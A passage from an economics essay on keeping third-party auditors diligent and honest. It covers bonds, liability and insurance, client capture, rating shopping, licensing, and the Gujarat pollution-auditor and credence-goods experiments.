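Collecting on a bond of this kind requires proof of careless work but not of harm. Under negligence, the injured party has to prove that careless work caused the harm. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and by that test the three-day audit in the example is negligent. Under strict liability, the injured party would not have to prove carelessness, only that the auditor cleared a faulty system and that the fault caused the harm.

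| Arrangement | What someone must prove | Extra expected cost of carelessness to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| $5m bond, 20% chance of detection | Careless work | $1.0m |
| Negligence, with a court that makes no mistakes | Harm, careless work and a connection between them | $17,500 |
| Strict liability | Harm caused by a fault in a system the auditor cleared | $15,000 |
| Strict liability with compulsory $1bn insurance, insurer sees effort | The same, and the auditor must satisfy the insurer beforehand | $3.0m in higher premiums |
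| Strict liability with compulsory $1bn insurance, insurer cannot see effort | Harm caused by a fault in a system the auditor cleared | Nothing |

Negligence has a slight advantage over strict liability in the table because a diligent auditor pays nothing under a negligence rule. For the same reason, parties with limited assets in Shavell's model start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence. Here that level is $220m, compared with $257m under strict liability. But if injured parties can prove carelessness in fewer than six cases out of seven, strict liability gives the stronger incentive.

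A later reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses Shavell's ranking of the two liability rules for care that costs money. Shavell had treated care as personal effort that doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. An evaluator's diligence consists largely of spending on staff time and equipment, so the reply may describe an audit organisation better than Shavell's model. However, if the evaluator has $5m in assets and the harm is $1bn, neither rule comes close to making diligence worth its cost to the evaluator.

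The audited firm's effort matters too, since a firm that builds carefully produces fewer faults for the auditor to miss. Feess and Nell (1998) studied the case where nobody can observe the auditor's or the manager's effort. They found that strict liability for the auditor could still work without punitive damages, provided it came with fairly priced insurance and an audit fee that depended on events.

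### Auditing standards and the auditor's wealth

A court that judges negligence needs a standard of adequate work. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models how such standards interact with liability. In the model, the audit fee reflects both the value of the information in the audit and the value of a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. A report from a rich auditor can therefore be worth more than an identical report from a poor one. If the damage were $1bn, report users could recover at most $5m from the small evaluator, but up to $300m from an auditor with that much in assets.

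*Audit Quality and Auditor Size* (Lennox, 1999) compares this "deep pockets" explanation of why large auditors are more accurate with an older one based on reputation, in which large auditors have more future profit from clients to lose. Deep pockets correspond to *B* in the condition, with the auditor's whole wealth standing in for a bond, and reputation corresponds to *V*.

Auditors can move their wealth out of reach of liability, though. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye 1995) predicts that once auditors may form limited liability companies, the wealthiest will do so and take money out of them. An auditor with $300m could then sign reports through a company with $5m. A bond is harder to evade because someone else already holds the money.

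Stricter standards can make audits worse when the standards are hard to meet. In *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality*, which models auditors of differing ability, a higher standard leads some of the least skilled to do worse work. A plausible reason is that an auditor who finds the standard too hard to meet gains little by almost meeting it. Training could help by making the standard easier to meet.

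The simple condition also assumes that adding liability never weakens auditors' incentive to avoid losing business. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) gives a model in which it can. Auditors work hard for fear of losing clients, but clients expect this, so the hard work does not improve an auditor's reputation. Once there are legal damages and a minimum standard, an auditor can choose to fall below the standard and risk being sued. If the damages are modest, this lets the auditor commit to less effort, and quality ends up lower than with reputation alone. The result concerns damages that depend on a standard of care, so it is more a warning against small liability than an argument against bonds.

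### What insurance does to effort

Lawmakers could require the evaluator to insure for the full $1bn. The EU AI Act already requires some assessors to carry liability insurance. Under strict liability, a fair premium would be $0.5m for a diligent audit and $3.5m for a careless one. If the insurer can tell whether the audit is diligent, the evaluator saves $3m in premiums by spending $0.7m on effort. The threat of a lawsuit could not achieve this, because an evaluator with no money could not pay damages after a disaster, whereas it must pay the premium beforehand.

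If the insurer cannot tell whether an auditor is careful, it charges every auditor the same premium, and a fully insured auditor has no financial reason to be careful. Insurers foresee this and charge $3.5m. Clients then pay $3.8m for a careless audit and its insurance, when a diligent audit and its insurance would have cost $1.5m. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) reaches the same general conclusion, that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they cannot.

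The harm from insurance that ignores effort depends on the auditor's wealth. Shavell's 1986 example is an electric utility worth $200m that has to insure a nuclear plant for $1bn. Without insurance, the utility has $200m at risk and might pay for more inspections and better training, but full cover may remove that incentive. The $5m evaluator had almost no such incentive to begin with, so full cover reduces its effort little. An auditor with $300m would have been diligent under strict liability, and full cover would make it careless.

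Few auditors in the evaluator's position would buy this insurance voluntarily, because nearly all the premium would cover damage they could not pay for themselves. In Shavell's model, injurers who are indifferent to risk buy no cover if their assets are less than the harm, and even risk-averse injurers buy none if their assets are low enough.

An insurer might try to restore the incentive with an exclusion, a clause that cancels cover if the auditor skipped required tests. This barely changes the small evaluator's incentive, because losing $1bn of cover after a disaster costs it only its own $5m. The victims also lose the insurance money. A deductible, the part of each claim that the auditor pays, has the same limit because the evaluator can't pay more than its $5m.

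Inspection is more promising because it can lead to a higher premium or a cancelled policy before anything goes wrong. If insurance is compulsory, cancellation also ends the auditor's business, which puts *V* at risk. The insurer has a strong reason to inspect because each careless audit it insures at the price for a diligent one adds $3m to its expected claims. But an insurer may be no better than a regulator at telling three days of attentive testing from three weeks of sitting idle on site.

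### Small auditors and the cost of capital

A large bond or asset requirement keeps out auditors who are competent but poor. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2m in assets would exclude people who could pay for the expected damage and might run the plant tolerably well. University groups and non-profit auditors could be excluded in the same way, and the remaining auditors could charge more.

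A surety, a company that guarantees the bond for a fee, would reduce the cash an auditor needs. But if the auditor never has to repay the surety, the bond becomes insurance and, like other insurance, depends on inspection to keep the auditor careful. Small auditors could also form an insurance pool. If 50 auditors share all claims equally, a careless member adds $3m to the pool's expected claims but bears only $60,000. A pool therefore has to inspect its members and expel careless ones, and it still needs reserves or reinsurance to cover a $1bn claim.

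Better detection lowers the barrier more directly. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the bond for an auditor without future profits, from $3.85m to about $1.9m. A licensing authority that spends more on inspection can therefore admit smaller auditors without accepting more carelessness.

### Defensive reports and liability caps

Auditors who pay heavily for missed faults but nothing for false alarms can protect themselves by warning about everything. Under strict liability, even a diligent auditor with $257m in assets expects to pay about $128,000 for each system it clears. It can avoid this by clearing nothing, or by adding so many qualifications that its report contains little information. Some auditors will leave the market instead. Rothenberg quotes the European Commission's 2008 argument that unlimited liability, combined with too little insurance, was keeping new firms out of international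 auditing and threatening existing ones. The Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' liability.

A high enough cap on liability need not weaken deterrence. In the example, $257m at stake is enough to make diligence more profitable than carelessness under strict liability, so a $300m cap would preserve the incentive while reducing a very wealthy auditor's exposure by $700m. A $5m cap would leave that auditor with too little at stake, like the small evaluator. Under the $300m cap, however, victims of a $1bn disaster would recover less than a third of their losses from the auditor and would need compensation for the rest from another source, such as the audited firm or a public fund.

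### Bad luck that looks like carelessness

Even a diligent auditor misses some faults, and a court hears the case only after the disaster. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, point out that courts judge auditors knowing an outcome the auditors could not know when they made their decisions. In an experiment described in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, professional judges who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

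In a model of financial auditing by Bigus and Georgiou (2025), a mildly biased judge leads auditors to exert excessive effort to satisfy the court. If the bias is strong, auditors find satisfying the judge too expensive and instead choose the effort that minimises their own costs plus expected damages, much as they would under strict liability. This level of effort is efficient in the model. The small evaluator would not benefit from that result, because its expected damages cannot exceed $5m.

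### Forfeiting the bond after a failed back-check

Some disasters might leave nobody able to sue, because the victims are dead or cannot identify the cause, or because the auditor closed years earlier. In those cases, a bond forfeited only after harm would deter no better than a lawsuit. A back-check, in which a second auditor independently repeats a sample of the work, allows the bond to be forfeited before any disaster, while the parties can still contest the decision. The person grading the audit also cannot be biased by knowing that a disaster followed.

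But a back-check that looks only for missed faults would rarely expose anyone, because most systems are sound. A diligent second auditor who repeated every audit in the example would find a missed fault in only about 3.2 per cent of careless audits and 0.5 per cent of diligent ones. With a difference of 2.7 percentage points, the bond would have to be about $28.5m. Repeating the tests that the first auditor claims to have run and comparing the results could expose invented work even on a sound system.

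The authority could also plant faults in some of the systems it sends for audit. If a third of audits contain a planted fault, and auditors miss these as often as they miss real ones, a bond of $3.85m is enough to make diligence more profitable than shirking. The evaluator with $5m could afford that bond. A diligent auditor would still lose about $128,000 per audit on average because it would miss some planted faults despite its effort, and clients would have to cover that loss in the fee.

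Requiring two failures makes a diligent auditor less likely to lose the bond through bad luck. Suppose the authority plants two faults in about 42 per cent of audits and takes the bond only if the auditor misses both. If the misses are independent, a careless auditor fails 49 per cent of these tests and a diligent one fails 1 per cent. The same bond still deters carelessness, and the diligent auditor's expected loss falls to about $16,000. The scheme works only if auditors cannot tell planted faults from real ones, since an auditor who can recognise a test will be diligent only when tested.

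## What changes when the audited firm pays

In Shapiro's model, clients want good work and turn down offers that are too cheap to be credible. An audited firm, by contrast, may want only a clean report, while the report users who want diligence do not hire the auditor. In January 2002, the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) attributes this mainly to the laboratory's wish to cut costs, but adds that the producers knew the testing was sloppy. The laboratory saved effort and the producers got their certificates, so neither had a reason to complain.

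### The value of pleasing the client

Let *S* be the value to an auditor of pleasing the client. It may include a renewed contract, other paid work or continued access to the client's products. A careless and lenient auditor gains *S* as well as the effort saving, so diligence pays only if

δ*q*(*V* + *B*) ≥ Δ*c* + *S*.

Future profits and the bond had to total $3.85m when *S* was zero, given an effort saving of $0.7m, a detection probability of 0.2 and an interest rate of 10 per cent. If *S* is $2m, they have to total $14.85m. The small evaluator with $5m to pledge falls well short, even if its future profits are worth another $3.85m. The requirement is somewhat lower if the auditor would also lose the client's favour on exposure. It falls to $12.65m if *S* consists entirely of future fees that would stop on exposure.

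A client has little reason to resent an honest report on a sound product, though it may dislike the delay and the questions. Pressure on the auditor is greatest once it has found a fault. By then it has already made the effort, so *S* is its only reason to keep quiet, and having $11m at stake would keep it honest. But an auditor that expects trouble from finding faults has a reason not to look for them, and the full condition applies to that auditor.

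### What happens to Carl Shapiro's results

A diligent audit costs more when the audited firm pays. An auditor that does one audit a year and posts no bond needs a fee of $2.35m, compared with $1.35m when the client wants diligence, and a firm that wants only a clean report has no reason to pay that fee.

Some audited firms pay for credibility. *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park 2003) models lenders who offer better terms to firms with a trusted auditor, so firms with good prospects pay more to hire one. This works only if the people who use the audit report can reward the firm. Lenders can do so by charging less interest, but people who live near a chemical plant usually have no way to reward its owner.

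Training also loses much of its effect, because it makes careful work easier without making clients less annoyed by bad news. In the earlier example, training reduced the effort saving from $0.7m to $0.5m. That cuts the amount an auditor must have at stake by 29 per cent when *S* is zero, but by only 7 per cent when *S* is $2m. A better-trained auditor also finds more faults, and so risks losing clients more often.

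Shapiro's objection to licensing where clients can see auditors' training depends on clients using that information to choose good auditors. A firm that pays for its own audit could use it to avoid them. Licensing at least prevents the firm from hiring an untrained auditor, so the argument for licensing over certification is stronger when the audited firm pays than in his model.

In Shapiro's model, the losers from licensing are clients who don't care much about quality. Here they are audited firms that wanted a cheap report, and their preferences are a poor guide to what society gains from diligence. In the earlier example of a possible $1bn disaster, a diligent audit cost $0.7m more and prevented $3m of expected damage, whether or not the client wanted it. Compulsory training that produces diligence is therefore more likely to be worth its cost here than in Shapiro's model, although training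 is less likely to produce diligence when the audited firm pays.

### One client against all the others

An auditor is tempted to be lenient to keep the profits from a single client, but it also has a reason to be honest because it could lose profits from all its clients. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo described both effects in two 1981 papers. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises and criticises her reasoning.

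DeAngelo assumed that an auditor has to learn a new client's systems, which makes the first audit more expensive. Suppose it costs $1.4m and later ones cost $1.0m. If auditors compete for a client that can switch freely, the fee settles at about $1.04m a year. The auditor charges about $0.36m less than the first audit costs, a practice known as low-balling, and recovers the loss through small profits in later years. The client can deprive the auditor of those profits by leaving after the first year, which gives it power over the auditor.

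An auditor caught being lenient to one client may lose its other clients too. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argues that the profits from all clients therefore act as collateral, giving large auditors more reason to be honest than small ones. The paper defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a problem in the client's accounts and reports it.

The simple condition shows how many clients an auditor needs. Suppose it has *n* equal clients, each bringing a profit of *m* a year, and one will leave if the auditor reports a fault. Honesty then costs the auditor future profits worth *m*/*r*. Leniency puts the profits from all *n* clients at risk, with a probability *q* of losing them. Diligence and honesty towards that client pay only if

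(*qn* − 1)*m*/*r* ≥ Δ*c*.

If *q* is 0.2, an auditor with five clients or fewer cannot meet this condition at any fee, because a higher fee also makes the unhappy client more valuable to the auditor. With six clients, a fee of $1.35m is enough. The required fee falls to about $1.09m with ten clients and about $1.07m with twenty, allowing for the auditor's temptation to be careless with every client at once. If *q* is 0.02, the auditor needs more than 50 clients.

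When clients differ in size, the auditor's future profits alone cannot keep it honest with any client whose share of those profits is larger than the detection probability *q*. An auditor that specialises in an industry with four large firms would have this problem with at least one of them unless *q* was above 25 per cent.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. They also found the connection between an auditor's collateral and its chance of discovering a problem vague. Large auditors do not always behave as the argument predicts. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it falsely certified the accounts of the energy company Enron. This may be because the partner in charge of a client can depend on that client even if the firm does not.

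### Bribes and the number of certifiers

Economists model secret deals between an auditor and the firm it audits as collusion between a supervisor and the party it supervises. In Jean Tirole's 1986 framework, as Strausz describes it, the two can make a hidden agreement and keep to it. A bribe *b* is worth λ*b* to the supervisor, where λ is at most 1, because hidden payments can be awkward. Andersen, for instance, allegedly received lucrative extra contracts from Enron instead of cash. Strausz assumes, as Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) do, that a certifier cannot forge a result without the producer's help.

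If a clean report is worth $4m to an audited firm and half of any bribe is lost in hiding it, the auditor can gain at most $2m from a bribe. A regulator could stop the auditor from suppressing faults by paying slightly more than $2m for each fault that others can reproduce. But this bounty would do little to encourage effort. In the earlier example, a diligent auditor finds a fault in 4.5 per cent of products and a careless one in 1.5 per cent. With a $2m bounty, diligence raises the auditor's expected reward by only $60,000 but costs an extra $0.7m.

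Strausz asked when a certifier's reputation is valuable enough to make it refuse bribes. In his model, a new producer arrives each period with a product whose quality lies between 0 and 1. The certifier charges a price *p* to inspect the product, at a cost *c*, and announce its quality. It can instead skip the inspection and sell the producer a top grade. Buyers learn the truth after using the product and never again trust a certifier that lied.

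Producers with quality above 2*p* pay for an honest inspection. The others sell uncertified products at a price of *p*, which is their average quality, and would pay up to 1 − *p* for a false top grade. The certifier stays honest if

λ(1 − *p*) ≤ (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)/*r*,

where *r* is the interest rate from one job to the next. The left side is the value of the bribe and the right side is the value of future honest business.

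To stay honest, a certifier may have to charge even more than the monopoly price. Raising its price slightly above that level barely reduces its profit, but it raises the price of uncertified products and so reduces the bribe their producers are willing to pay. The effect is small in the simplest case, where inspection is free and bribes lose no value. There, the monopoly price of 0.25 keeps the certifier honest at interest rates up to 16.7 per cent, and the best price for sustaining honesty, about 0.29, raises that limit to 17.2 per cent.

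The number of certifiers matters far more. At the same price, two certifiers who share the work equally stay honest only at interest rates up to 8.6 per cent, and three only up to 5.7 per cent. Strausz concluded that price competition tends to leave a single certifier, charging the lowest price at which people can trust it. He assumed that buyers always discover a lie. If they discover only one lie in five, the single certifier's interest-rate limit falls from 17.2 to 3.4 per cent.

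*Honest versus Misleading Certification* (Mahenc, 2015) models environmental labels and finds that certification can be honest only if the certifier cares more about social welfare than about its own revenue. That would favour public or charitable auditors over profitable ones, whereas Strausz's result favours an auditor with a lot of profit to lose.

### Shopping for the best report

An audited firm may not need to corrupt anyone if it can hire several auditors and publish only the report it likes. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) analyse this problem for bond-rating agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game*. This Shapiro is Joel Shapiro, not Carl Shapiro, who wrote the licensing model.

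In their model, a rating agency forms an imperfect opinion of an investment and proposes a rating. The company selling the investment pays only if it decides to publish the rating. The agency inflates bad ratings whenever its fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation. Some investors recognize this, while others trust the ratings. Inflation is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures expose false ratings. It is also more likely for large or repeat customers, which broadly matches the calculation about client shares.

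Two honest agencies are less efficient than one, because the seller can discard the worse rating. Audits can have the same problem. A diligent auditor in the earlier example misses one fault in ten. If a firm can try three such auditors and their misses are independent, a faulty product has a 27 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report. The chance that a product with a published clean report is faulty rises from about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent, even though all three auditors were diligent and honest.

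This can cause harm even when report users are not naive. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, studied investors who correctly allow for hidden ratings. These investors do not overpay on average, but they learn less from the ratings and make worse investments.

Competition may also affect whether rating agencies tell the truth. In *Credit Rating and Competition*, Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010) found that competing agencies are more prone to inflate ratings than a monopoly. Bolton and colleagues' results are more mixed, since two honest agencies are better than one that inflates. They also found that requiring every seller to buy ratings from both agencies would be better than letting sellers choose. Requiring firms to publish every audit report they commission would prevent them from openly shopping for a favorable one, but an auditor could still hint at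 its findings before anyone signs a contract.

### Restricting entry to keep auditors honest

Svorny defends restricted entry on the grounds that it gives doctors more to lose, and the same argument applies to auditors. Restricting entry also gives each auditor more clients, which makes it easier to defy any one of them.

Suppose 60 firms need an audit every year and *q* is 0.2. If 20 auditors have three clients each, no fee is high enough to keep them honest. Six auditors with ten clients each stay honest at a fee of about $1.09m, and three with 20 each stay honest at about $1.07m. Honest audits are cheaper with three auditors than with six, provided the auditors do not use their market power to charge more.

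McLennan and Park found a similar result for accountants. In their model, trusted auditors earn higher fees than others because newcomers cannot acquire the same reputation. The smallest bribe a trusted auditor would accept equals the value of its future fees multiplied by the chance of getting caught. As the trusted group grows, its fees eventually fall and its members have less to lose. Beyond a certain size, the group can no longer stay honest. But McLennan and Park assume both this barrier to entry and that every auditor caught lying has to leave the industry.

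That second assumption is hard to accept when only three auditors remain. If a regulator closes one of the three, the other two must each take on ten more clients, a 50% increase. If it closes one of six, the other five must each take on only two more. The three auditors can see this and may conclude that the regulator won't carry out its threat.

Let *w* be the probability that the regulator really withdraws the licence of an auditor caught being careless. The condition becomes

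δ*q*(*wV* + *B*) ≥ Δ*c* + *S*.

With six auditors and *w* at 0.9, a fee of about $1.09m still keeps them honest. With three auditors, the fee has to be $1.35m if *w* is 0.3, and no fee is enough if *w* is 0.25. Having fewer auditors can therefore stop being an advantage well before the threat disappears.

Strausz's single certifier has the same problem in an extreme form. Bolton and colleagues note that when a monopoly agency gets caught, its customers have no other agency to use. Buyers in Strausz's model can safely ignore a dishonest certifier because certification there only redistributes money, without adding to total welfare. A government that requires audits for public safety cannot do without an auditor as easily.

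The American credit-rating industry had both a barrier to entry and high profits. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission created a special category of recognised agencies, and mergers later reduced the original seven to three. Bolton and colleagues describe extremely high profit margins, yet many of the top ratings the agencies gave to complex products collapsed in 2007 and 2008. This is only one example, but it makes it hard to argue that protected profits are enough by themselves.

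Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal suggests that even a very large auditor can close. It also reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four, so losing another would do more harm. McLennan and Park mention that many Andersen employees found work at the remaining large firms, which preserved much of the capacity to do audits. A regulator could make the threat of closure more credible by planning such transfers in advance, although staff who can easily move to a new employer have less to fear from the old one's failure.

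Penalties short of closure are easier to carry out. The regulator could bar an auditor from taking new clients for a year, suspend the staff responsible or seize its bond. The bond matters most where *w* is low, because seizing it does not remove the auditor from the market. If nobody believes that the regulator will withdraw a licence, the bond has to supply the whole $14.85m. The profits from restricted entry can help the auditor afford the bond, but they no longer deter carelessness on their own.

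### Changing who chooses and who pays

A regulator can also try to reduce *S* directly. Suppose the $2m consists of $1.2m for the chance of renewal, $0.6m for other work and $0.2m for continued access. The table compares the remedies using these invented figures, treating *V* and *B* as before.

| Arrangement | Value of pleasing the client (*S*) | Future profits and bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| The audited firm chooses and pays | $2.0m | $14.85m |
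| Fixed fee, but the firm still chooses | $2.0m | $14.85m |
| Fees from a common pool, but the firm still chooses | $2.0m | $14.85m |
| Compulsory rotation every five years | $1.18m in the first year, $0.8m in the last | $10.34m, falling to $8.25m |
| A third party assigns the auditor | $0.8m | $8.25m |
| Assignment with a ban on other work for the client | $0.2m | $4.95m |

If the firm pays a fixed fee regardless of the result, it cannot offer more for a clean report. It can still choose a lenient auditor next time, and auditors who cannot compete on price may compete by being lenient. Pooled fees have the same weakness. If firms pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, no firm can withhold a fee, but an auditor still gets more work by attracting more firms.

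Fixed fees may also reduce effort. Bolton and colleagues considered a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies, under which sellers would pay before the agency did its analysis. In their model, upfront fees combined with compulsory publication remove inflated ratings and ratings shopping. But if nobody can observe an agency's effort, an agency that has already been paid does as little as possible. They therefore thought someone would have to oversee the agencies' methods. They noted that this problem does not affect the quality of analytical models the agency builds before it collects the fee. By the same reasoning, a fixed fee need not discourage auditors from training, but diligence on each audit would have to come from the licence, the bond or inspection.

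Rotation makes renewal less valuable because the relationship has to end. But an auditor in the first of five years still has four years of fees to protect, so rotation works best when the client cannot dismiss the auditor early. Each change also repeats the cost of learning the client's systems, which is an extra $0.4m every five years in the low-balling example. A new auditor may also miss faults that one experienced with the client would recognise. Evidence on long relationships is hard to interpret because the pairs that stay together differ from those that part. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, show that this biases the usual comparisons between long and short relationships.

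A ban on other work stops firms from using it to reward a lenient auditor, but it also leaves the auditor with less to lose. Strausz criticized the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting in the United States after the Enron scandal, for this second effect. By the earlier calculation, when *q* is 0.2, earning equal consulting profits from every client makes an auditor more honest if it has more than five clients and less honest if it has fewer. The ban is therefore most useful for auditors that depend on a few clients.

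Letting the audited firm pay may also have an advantage. Stahl and Strausz (2017) found that certification can be more informative when sellers pay for it, because buyers also learn something when a certificate is missing. An inspection that buyers arrange is informative only if it takes place. This advantage depends on sellers being free to go without certification, so it disappears if the law requires every seller to have an audit.

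Having a third party assign auditors is the strongest remedy because the client no longer decides whether to renew them. It works best with pooled fees, so that the firm controls neither the appointment nor the payment. The assigning body needs a reason to care about diligence, and random assignment would give good auditors no more work than bad ones. If the body instead gives more audits to those who do well in back-checks, auditors can get more work by being diligent. This idea is related to reforms that economists tested on environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

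Assignment would also let the regulator license more auditors. Without it, no fee would be high enough to make honesty worthwhile for the 20 auditors with three clients each. If assignment leaves clients no way to reward or punish auditors, a fee of about $1.14m is enough, and closing one of the 20 would leave only three firms needing a new auditor.

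## Experiments on auditors and on sellers whose work cannot be judged

Economists have tested assigned auditors, pooled fees and back-checks together in one large two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for about half of 473 industrial plants and keep the old rules for the rest. All the auditors already had the regulator's approval, so the experiment tests how incentives affect auditors who have already entered the profession. It gives no evidence on whether the entry requirements improve audits.

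### Licensed auditors under the old rules

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Only auditors certified by the regulator may do these audits, so this certification is a form of licensing.

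Gujarat's licence for auditors was already demanding on paper. Each audit team had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports and void that auditor's reports on other plants.

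The audits were still unreliable. Duflo and colleagues had engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, while the colleges found 41 per cent within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

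The auditors also reported too few very low readings. An auditor who only wanted to please a clean plant would have no reason to hide these. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking and documenting a proper measurement. If so, the auditors were saving effort as well as being lenient.

Audit prices are further evidence of this. At 50 rupees to the dollar, plants under the old rules paid about $480 for an audit on average, and auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. Auditors who charged so little were probably skipping some of the measurements. They also ran little risk of being caught, because the regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them. In terms of the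 simple condition, the detection probability *q* was close to zero, and the licence was worth little because the work paid so poorly.

### Four changes at once

The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The table lists each change and how it fits the condition δ*q*(*wV* + *B*) ≥ Δ*c* + *S*.

| Change | How it worked in Gujarat | Likely effect |
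|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant had to use the auditor it was given | Reduces the value of pleasing the client (*S*) |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Every auditor received $900 per audit, whatever the result | Reduces *S* and covers the cost of real measurements |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of readings without warning, typically about ten days later | Raises *q* |
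| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700 | Adds a small penalty that does not depend on losing the licence |

The pool held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment does not show how firms would react to a levy that paid for auditors they had not chosen. Auditors liked the new terms, and in both years more volunteered than the researchers needed.

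### Fewer false reports and less pollution

At the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked plants in both groups. False reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common under the new rules, a fall of about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

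Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that readings under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. These firms had the same staff, training and licence wherever they worked, so a lack of competence cannot explain their false reports under the old rules. When the comparison also takes account of the back-checks, the estimate is similar in size to the one for all auditors, but so few firms worked in both groups that it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

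Plants responded to more honest auditors by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants, mainly because of cleaner waste water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. The proportion of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which may be due to chance.

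The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator was most likely to penalise them. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off the plant's power less than 10 per cent of the time. Plants at more than ten times the limit received one of these penalties over 70 per cent of the time. More accurate audit reports seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

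Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that these figures are far from definitive, partly because they include only some of the cost of reducing pollution.

Several features of the study could have distorted the results. Between a quarter and a little over a third of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. Adjusting for the kinds of plant that did file reduces the estimated fall in false reports from 23 to 19 percentage points. The colleges did not choose plants under the old rules entirely at random, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

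### What the timing of accuracy pay adds

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant and still invent their readings. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor would still be tempted not to measure.

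Pay for accuracy began a year after the other new rules, so its effect can be roughly estimated. In the first year, auditors under the new rules already reported more pollution than the others, so some improvement came without accuracy pay. Their reported readings declined over that year, probably because plants were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began, the readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group.

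The researchers did not randomize when accuracy pay began, though, and other things changed at the same time. They showed auditors how the pay formula would have scored their first-year work, which may have convinced the auditors that someone was comparing the figures. They also reassigned auditors to plants. Either change could account for part of the jump.

The bonus was probably too small to work on its own. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the extra travel, sampling and laboratory work for an honest audit cost about $520. An auditor in the most accurate half earned only $350 more per audit than one in the bottom quarter, so an auditor who cared only about this bonus would have skipped the work. Auditors must have had other reasons to do it, perhaps that they feared losing their certificate or that leniency no longer attracted clients.

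The figures are also hard to reconcile with the theory that auditors behave well because they have large profits to protect. The fixed fee was about $420 above the average price under the old rules, which is less than the extra cost of doing the work, so honest auditors did not earn much more than before. Better detection and less pressure from clients are more plausible explanations, though the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

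Some further evidence suggests that back-checks mattered. Auditors at plants under the old rules had no reason to expect back-checks until the colleges arrived near the end of the experiment. After that, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at these plants, as if they had revised their estimate of *q*. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.

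### A laboratory market with four safeguards

Researchers can separate the effects of different safeguards more easily in a laboratory. In 2011, Dulleck and Kerschbamer, with Matthias Sutter, tested their theory of credence goods on 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for money.

Each seller posted one price for a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points, and another for a thorough treatment, which cost 6. A buyer who agreed to trade was equally likely to have a minor problem or a serious one, and only the thorough treatment would solve the serious one. Only the seller learned which problem the buyer had. The buyer received 10 points if the problem was solved and nothing if it was not. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. Groups of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds.

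The researchers switched four safeguards on and off in all 16 combinations:

- Under liability, sellers could not give the cheap treatment to a buyer with a serious problem.
- Under verifiability, sellers had to charge the price of the treatment they gave.
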